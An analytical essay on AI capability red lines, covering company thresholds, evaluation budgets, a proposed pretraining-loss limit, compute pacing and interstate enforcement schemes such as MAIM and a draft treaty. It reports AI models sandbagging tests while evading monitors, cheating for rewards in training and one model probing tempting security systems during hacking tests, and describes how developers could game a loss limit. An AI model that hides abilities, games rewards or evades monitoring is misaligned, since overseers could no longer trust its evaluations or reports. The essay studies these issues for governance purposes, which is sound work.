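Until October 2024, Anthropic relied on tests specified in advance to detect when a model had crossed a capability threshold. That month, it began requiring its staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below each threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, though it hadn't concluded that the model could. It released the model with the ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft.

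Obama's officials had wanted "airtight" evidence before they would treat Assad as having crossed the line. Anthropic reversed the burden of proof, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. It could accept them because a false alarm meant some unnecessary filtering and security work but didn't keep the model off the market.

But eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That is plausible, but a company can't expect outsiders to take on trust its reason for relaxing a requirement just before having to meet it.

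### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI faced a harder case in August 2026, because its framework called for a halt at the Critical level. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says this threshold sounds "extremely high".

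In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. By 1 September it was sure that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Some of these might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer vulnerabilities, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

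One browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" systems, so the rating required judgment, and OpenAI decided against its own interest. It might have found that decision harder if the rating had required a halt.

OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules and let the rest continue. It also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. But the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face hack, which didn't involve Astra, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the slowdown. The visible break-in probably influenced OpenAI at least as much as the rising score did.

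OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The 2025 framework had called for a halt until the company specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as planned. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that in late September the company was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted before large training runs.

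The new safeguards were substantial. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computation being monitored. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with tempting security systems within reach. Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Still, OpenAI already had a Critical model waiting for release when it decided which safeguards were enough for one.

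The evidence in the September announcement came from OpenAI's own evaluation. In August OpenAI had said it would also work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities. The published benchmark results reflect the wider cyber access OpenAI planned to give defenders, so they are a better guide to the model's abilities than to what an ordinary customer could get from it.

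### How far a test score can mislead

A developer also has to decide how much computation a model may use during a test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied this limit and measured the models' time horizons on cyber tasks. A time horizon here is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

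The model's horizon was 2 hours on the smaller budget and 14 hours on the larger one, so if a company set a threshold at 8 hours, the budget would determine whether the model crossed it. AISI had estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes about 2.8 doublings, so switching to the larger budget raises the measured horizon as much as about 13 months of progress would.

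Testing a model with too little computation can only make it look weaker than it is, whereas seismic estimates of a bomb's yield could be too high or too low. OpenAI therefore treats any single set of tests as a lower bound on ability. More computation doesn't improve results on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual computing budget. Extra computation helps most on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as hacking, and this is also where failing to notice that a model had crossed a threshold would be most worrying.

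Models can also tell that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when researchers told Astra to do this, it could do so without its monitors noticing. A low score from such a model is now weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, though Astra's Critical rating suggests that it didn't underperform in its own cyber tests.

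Even with a perfect score, a company wouldn't know how much danger that score represents. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreement on how to do the same for AI, whose failures are much harder to list in advance.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

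Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to deal with it, and even supporters saw problems. Almost all favoured measures that would make companies' work more visible, such as compulsory reporting.

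The main objection was that making a threshold more precise ties it less closely to the danger it stands for. One forecaster called this "an inherent struggle". "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry but can't be measured, and a benchmark score that anyone can check may have little to do with losing control of AI. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. A former company researcher still saw some appeal in a red line, calling it "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

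The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The researchers invited 182 people, found many of them through personal contacts, and had an AI model sort the answers into positions. The study is better evidence of the arguments experts make than of how many experts hold each view.

Anthropic's experience with its automated research threshold supports the main objection. The company added the threshold in 2024, split it in two in 2025, and revised it again in April and July 2026. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress, which could turn a 9-fold annual gain into an 81-fold one because progress compounds.

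In July Anthropic clarified that a constant overall pace of progress wouldn't meet its threshold, even if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be. That makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI researchers without meeting this test, provided other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic's other test, the replacement of its entire research staff, would cover only the extreme case.

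A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it can work as a superhuman research scientist or if it produces progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. There is no natural break at either a twofold or a fivefold speedup.

### When a company moves its own line

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

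Its reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. The earlier arithmetic gives this argument some support. Suppose a company would lose 30 units by pausing. The pause might avert only 5 units of harm if its rivals continue, but 50 if they all stop. Pausing is then worthwhile only if the rivals pause too.

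Critics mainly object that Anthropic broke its promise. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on that promise when making important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that its rivals might not pause, and a promise to pause matters most when they don't. By its own account, the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before anything had tested it. Announcing the change was more honest than breaking the promise under pressure later, but the change still gives outsiders reason to doubt the company's next voluntary limit.

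The other developers do no better on the same test. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to confirm the rival's release, admit the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk that year. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, an argument Zvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

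The companies also control who does the measuring. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Some revisions tightened the rules. Anthropic has added thresholds since 2023, and in April 2026 it gave the trust that oversees it the power to request outside reviews. If a model has crossed the automated research threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay development when it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or when every competitor with such a model can show that it has the risk under control. This promise does not cover a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

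Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Its rivals define their thresholds differently and choose their own test budgets. This is one argument for a single limit that every company could measure the same way.

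## The proposed common limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that AI developers agree on a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross it until they could better understand and monitor their models.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Testers show the model the start of a sentence and record the probability it gave to the token that comes next. They repeat this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 40 percent chance would have a loss of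 0.92. At 50 percent, the loss would be 0.69.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that later techniques mainly make use of it. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing mathematical breakthroughs.

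Extrapolating from this record, Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and harder to audit. Developers would therefore wait at the limit for a milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

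The window is a guess based on a few past models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The 50 percent mark, a loss of 0.693, falls inside the window, but there is no reason for a new ability to appear there.

### Seven weeks from one side to the other

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same unseen text from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that.

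Crossing the 0.02-wide window would take about eleven months at the old pace (0.02 / 0.022 = 0.91 years) and about seven weeks at the new one (0.02 / 0.156 = 0.13 years). A disputed difference of 0.01 would correspond to more than five months of progress at the old pace and just over three weeks at the new one. Faster progress reduces the time each error represents, but it also leaves less time to settle the dispute. If two companies spent seven weeks disputing a reading of 0.70, the next model could already be at 0.68.

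The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the acceleration might be partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the trend. Recent models may also train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured models with downloadable weights on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and found that the choice of data made little difference.

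### Different tokens, different scores

Companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 760 for each. One company's software cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its model has a loss of 0.76 per token. The other's cuts it into 1,200, so its model has a loss of 0.63 and appears to have passed below the window.

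In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, because testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, which is far simpler than correcting a seismic reading for the rock under Kazakhstan. But Manheim's complaint was partly about good faith, since rivals had to explain why OpenAI's measure needed correcting to be fair.

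The companies also use different test data. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, but only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, according to Faisal (*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They also note that Pachocki hasn't said who would judge compliance.

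### Making the score worse on purpose

A loss limit would give a company that wanted to keep training a reason to seek a bad test score instead of a good one. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter.

A company could use a subtler trick and train its model to reserve 5 percent of the probability in every prediction for a meaningless symbol. This multiplies the probability of each correct token by 0.95, which adds 0.05 to the loss, so a model at 0.69 would score 0.74. Users would lose nothing, because ordinary software could discard the symbol, and the company would gain about 17 weeks at the 2026 pace.

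Auditors would probably catch both tricks if they could read the training code and data. They could also train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities came back. They would find it harder to judge a company that switched to predicting several tokens at once, or chose training data that happened to worsen its score. A poor score doesn't prove bad faith. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity, because the measure also depends on how confident each model is.

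Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and listed gaming among three drawbacks of a loss limit. He thinks a company could worsen its score at almost no cost, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but considers loss harder to game than most other plausible measures. That may be true, but being harder to game than most alternatives is little reassurance if the whole agreement depends on this one number.

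### What happens after pretraining

The other two drawbacks on Kaplan's list concern reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they want. Pretraining loss doesn't register any of the resulting gains. The figures below come from 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, which compares OpenAI's losses with scores on an index Anthropic uses to combine many tests:

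| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz sees the same problem in OpenAI's wider record. The company's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later training.

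Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He compared the losses, release dates and Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The index is public and combines many tests. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. About 52 percent of the progress would therefore have continued, with an error range of 35 to 75 percent.

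Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress if his result applies to the leading companies' models, but he isn't sure it does. The companies in his data were also free to improve their pretraining. Under a limit, they would move researchers and computing power to the later stages, so the remaining progress could be faster than he estimates.

Kaplan also worries about the shift to reinforcement learning that limiting only pretraining could cause, because he thinks models are more likely to develop the wrong aims at that stage. A model can collect rewards by cheating during this training, and Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

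Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't measure advances made outside pretraining, and his proposal includes "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues treat the gap as a reason to add more limits later, though they think current pretrained models may be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. If they're right, those limits might come too late. Manheim would first stop training completely until companies had agreed on rules.

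### Advances that pile up

A limit on trained models doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to train new ones. Suppose the limit holds at 0.70 for six months while researchers find improvements that would lower loss by 0.156 a year. The first company to use them could go from 0.70 to about 0.62 in a single training run and skip the entire window. Iran did something similar with uranium when it kept its 20 percent stock under Israel's limit while adding centrifuges.

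Waiting also makes the agreement harder to keep. Each month, a company would gain more by crossing the limit first, while the embarrassment of breaking its promise stays about the same. A rival could steal the unused methods too. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, expects that a theft by China would probably end the slowdown. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that resuming is safe, which would leave companies waiting for a milestone they couldn't reach.

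Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI lets something accumulate that could fuel a burst of progress later. They argue that such a burst would make the limit harmful only if it outweighed the time gained beforehand, and that companies could lift the limit gradually. They favour the proposal as it stands, but would like it much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

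### Why one number can't rank every model

Better measurement wouldn't solve the whole problem, because models can be good at different things. Take two invented models and their scores out of 100 on tests of hacking and biology:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90 | 60 |
| Biology | 40 | 75 |
| Average, equal weights | 65 | 67.5 |
| Average, hacking counted twice | 73 | 65 |

Model B has the higher average if the two subjects count equally, and model A does if hacking counts double. A limit of 70 on the average would allow both models under equal weighting but stop A if hacking counts double. More accurate tests wouldn't settle which weighting is right, because the choice depends on which danger worries people more. Companies would also know which weighting favoured their own model.

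The units are also a problem. An EA Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise or fall in step with it. Nobody knows how low loss can go. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but 13 percent if it is 0.30.

A combined index at least captures the gains from later training. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index treats tests rather like exam questions of varying difficulty, so it can place two models on one scale even if they took different tests. But the estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Top scores have been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so the range spans about five months of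 progress. A limit on the index would have nearly the same trouble with disputed readings as a limit on loss.

Separate limits avoid the argument over weights. Limits of 80 for hacking and 70 for biology would stop both invented models. Kaplan suggests tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Gaming one measure wouldn't get a developer past the others. But each extra limit makes a false alarm more likely. If each of four limits had an independent 5 percent chance of stopping a harmless model, the chance of at least one stopping it would be about 19 percent.

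### Limiting research or the rate of progress

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the inputs to companies' research instead of its outputs. In its example, a company cuts the share of its computing power that it uses to improve capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent, and uses more to serve customers. The company would log every job on its chips, convert usage on different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

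This would slow the search for better methods, so fewer would accumulate, although the company could switch its spare chips back to research later. It also covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The difficult part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

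Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to around 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. An error of 6 percentage points would let a company with a 20 percent cap use 26 percent, which is 30 percent more than allowed. Capping the share also doesn't limit a company's total computing power. If that total tripled, the company could stay within its 20 percent cap while using the equivalent of 60 percent of its old total.

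Some of the necessary figures may become public anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

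Regulators could instead limit how fast capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require such limits, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Regulators would not have to guess whether danger begins at a loss of 0.70 or 0.68. If the rule capped the percentage by which loss could fall each year, differences in how companies split text into tokens would also mostly cancel out, because regulators would compare each company's models with its own earlier ones.

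But measuring how fast loss falls takes two readings. If each could be off by 0.01, the difference could be off by 0.02, which is nearly five months of progress under a cap of 0.05 a year. Regulators would also have to decide whether a company that made no progress one year could make twice the allowed progress the next. And a limit on the rate only delays a dangerous model, so it helps only if people use the extra time to get better at overseeing such models.

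Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the growth limits are among them, loss could fall by another 0.23 before they start, assuming the 2026 pace continues. That is as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to the model that began making mathematical breakthroughs.

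## Proposals to enforce AI red lines between states

Limits that American companies or regulators adopt do not stop projects in China, and vice versa. Several proposals since 2025 call for governments to enforce limits on each other's AI development. The two most detailed include attacks on data centres as a last resort.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy for superintelligence with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They argued that a state with sole control of such an AI could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals would disable the project before it got that far. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after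 the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

MAIM is only loosely comparable to Cold War deterrence, in which states threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) instead compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

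The main trigger is "intelligence recursion", which means fully autonomous AI research and development. AI tools that merely help human researchers don't count. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and expects this to take months and to be noticeable from outside, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development.)

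This leaves many cases unclear. Suppose AI does 90 percent of a laboratory's research this spring and 99 percent by autumn, with one engineer still approving each experiment. The research is not fully autonomous, but it may be nearly as fast as if it were. The proposal leaves such cases to talks between governments, which could revise their red lines as the technology changes.

The responses form an escalation ladder, from small and secret to large and open:

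1. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run.
2. Open cyberattacks.
3. Physical attacks on data centres.
4. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Starting with mild sabotage gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the rival learns from early attacks that it has crossed a line. They also say that MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. It is hard to have both, because a company that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and carry on.

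### A treaty with the threat written in

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits on training compute:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
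| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The proposed ban applies to training compute above a hundredth of California's threshold, a limit that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded in mid-2025. The drafters set it low because nobody knows where the danger begins. They would also ban research into better training methods and chips, because a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training gets more efficient.

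The draft regulates chips so that compliance with its limits can be checked. Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer that stayed under the chip limit would take a very long time to break the compute limit. Governments would also rely on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

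If a government suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The two states that most need inspecting could therefore each veto an inspection of their own territory, which is the kind of veto that snapback got around.

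Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group, whether or not it has joined the treaty, when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, they come after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker has to name its targets publicly and say what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or to retaliate.

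Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They stated theirs explicitly because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and think it works better when everyone understands the consequences. Doing so also let them add restrictions, such as a ban on using AI as a pretext for seizing territory.

I find the second reason more convincing. Explicit rules could make it harder to disguise an ordinary war as AI enforcement. But a government whose data centre has just been bombed is unlikely to hold back because it once signed a promise to do so, and a state outside the treaty hasn't made that promise. The drafters say that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

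### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign suggested, for example, keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that can copy themselves without permission, but it left governments to choose the lines and the penalties.

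Some of these examples don't involve a continuous quantity. An AI either has authority to launch a nuclear weapon or it doesn't. A line is harder to draw for the ability to self-replicate, because a model might succeed in 2 percent of attempts one year and 20 percent the next.

Two days after the campaign's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. The campaign's deadline is now weeks away, and there is no public sign of the agreement it asked for.

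### No obvious moment to act

Most critics of MAIM first question what would trigger sabotage. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved towards superintelligence gradually. MIRI raises the same objection about recursion, because AI speeds up researchers by degrees. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early critique published by the think tank RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

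In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr has since argued that gradual progress is also reassuring. He expects progress to come through "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others, so no single advance would let one state dominate. That would remove much of the reason for a surprise attack, but a defender could still be defeated slowly, through steps that were each too small to fight over.

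Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also apply vague terms such as "reasonable". These are fair examples of useful ambiguity, but a blackout is a visible event, even if nobody knows how large it must be to bring retaliation, and courts have judges whose rulings both sides accept. A government that suspects a rival of automating its research has no visible event to respond to and no judge to settle the dispute.

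### Attacking on an estimate

Rivals also can't see each other's unreleased models. A Modern War Institute article calls this the problem of "threshold observability". According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a government that counts chips could see a rival preparing a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence. It could also miss a new training method that needs few chips. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that required much less infrastructure than competing American models.

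Proponents of MAIM say that threats of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because the threat depends on a line that the defender can monitor, and the defender needs the inspections to monitor it. The defender could spy instead, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that MAIM requires an odd level of security, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in the Chinese or American government.

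An attack based on a doubtful estimate may look like aggression. Training an AI model is normal and legal, as Wildeford and Delaney stress, while firing missiles at a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, so sabotage is self-defence, and that opinion will shift as governments understand the danger. The self-defence argument holds only if the rival really was making such a bid. It is still disputed whether Iran had decided to build a bomb by June 2025, even though inspectors had measured its uranium far better than anyone can measure a foreign AI model.

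Even if the estimate were right, the threat of sabotage might not deter a determined rival. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. If success is worth 100 units to the rival and sabotage would work 80 percent of the time, continuing gains the rival 20 units on average, compared with nothing for stopping. The threat deters only if the project's expense and any further punishment together exceed 20 units.

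Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows it down, and that a rival reveals its intentions by refusing all talks. They also think large data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. These claims are compatible, because a few strikes could badly delay a country's AI development without ending it. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

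MIRI's criticism also supports its own plan, and David Abecassis worked on both the critique and the draft treaty. RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw the opposite lesson in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would not restrict the pace of AI, and would make the United States more resilient to whatever results.

### A model slightly over the limit

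Suppose two states have agreed on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and State A's spies report that State B has trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such reports are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.5, so the true figure is probably between 0.8 and 1.8 × 10²⁴. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and State A knows nothing else, there is about an 81 percent chance that State B broke the limit.

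Under MAIM, a single training run of this size doesn't count as a recursion, so A would have little reason to sabotage B unless talks had also made the compute limit a red line. If they had, A would complain, demand an explanation and perhaps begin covert sabotage. Because the model already exists, A would have to interfere with the chips running it or with B's next training run.

Suppose the excess itself would do A 5 units of harm and a war would do 200. Sabotage that prevented the harm would save 4 units on average, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of war were below 2 percent. If A instead thought the run was the start of a dash that would do 80 units of harm, it could accept a risk of war of up to about 32 percent. The report on B's model is the same in both cases, so A's decision depends far more on its guess about what B will do next than on the report. MAIM offers no rule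 for making that guess.

The draft treaty handles the measurement error much better. It requires B to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and admit inspectors. If B complied, the inspectors should have good records, so nobody needs to rely on spies. B would have to halt a run that exceeded the limit and get permission to resume. If B kept the run secret, it broke the treaty whether the true figure was 0.8 or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because both are at least 80 times the reporting threshold. The draft also assumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so B couldn't easily dismiss the excess as trivial.

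State A would then notify B, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy A, it could ask for a challenge inspection. A small country would probably have to accept one, but China or the United States could veto it. A would be left with sanctions and, if it thought its evidence credible enough, an attack under Article XII, which doesn't require the Council's permission beforehand. The Council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so if A were also a member it could block a finding against itself.

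The Global Call has no procedure for such a case, because its signatories left enforcement to a future agreement.

### More visible triggers

The secret run shows the advantage of basing a red line on whether a state has declared something instead of how far its technology has advanced. Several other triggers would also be easier to see than a model's abilities:

| Trigger | How outsiders would know | What it would miss |
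|---|---|---|
| A very large data centre | Satellite images, heat and power use | What the chips are doing; training spread over small sites |
| An undeclared chip cluster | Sales records, whistleblowers, inspections | Clusters under the limit; research that needs few chips |
| Expelled or blocked inspectors | Known the same day | Cheating by a state that still admits inspectors |
| A declared superintelligence project | Public statements | Secret projects |

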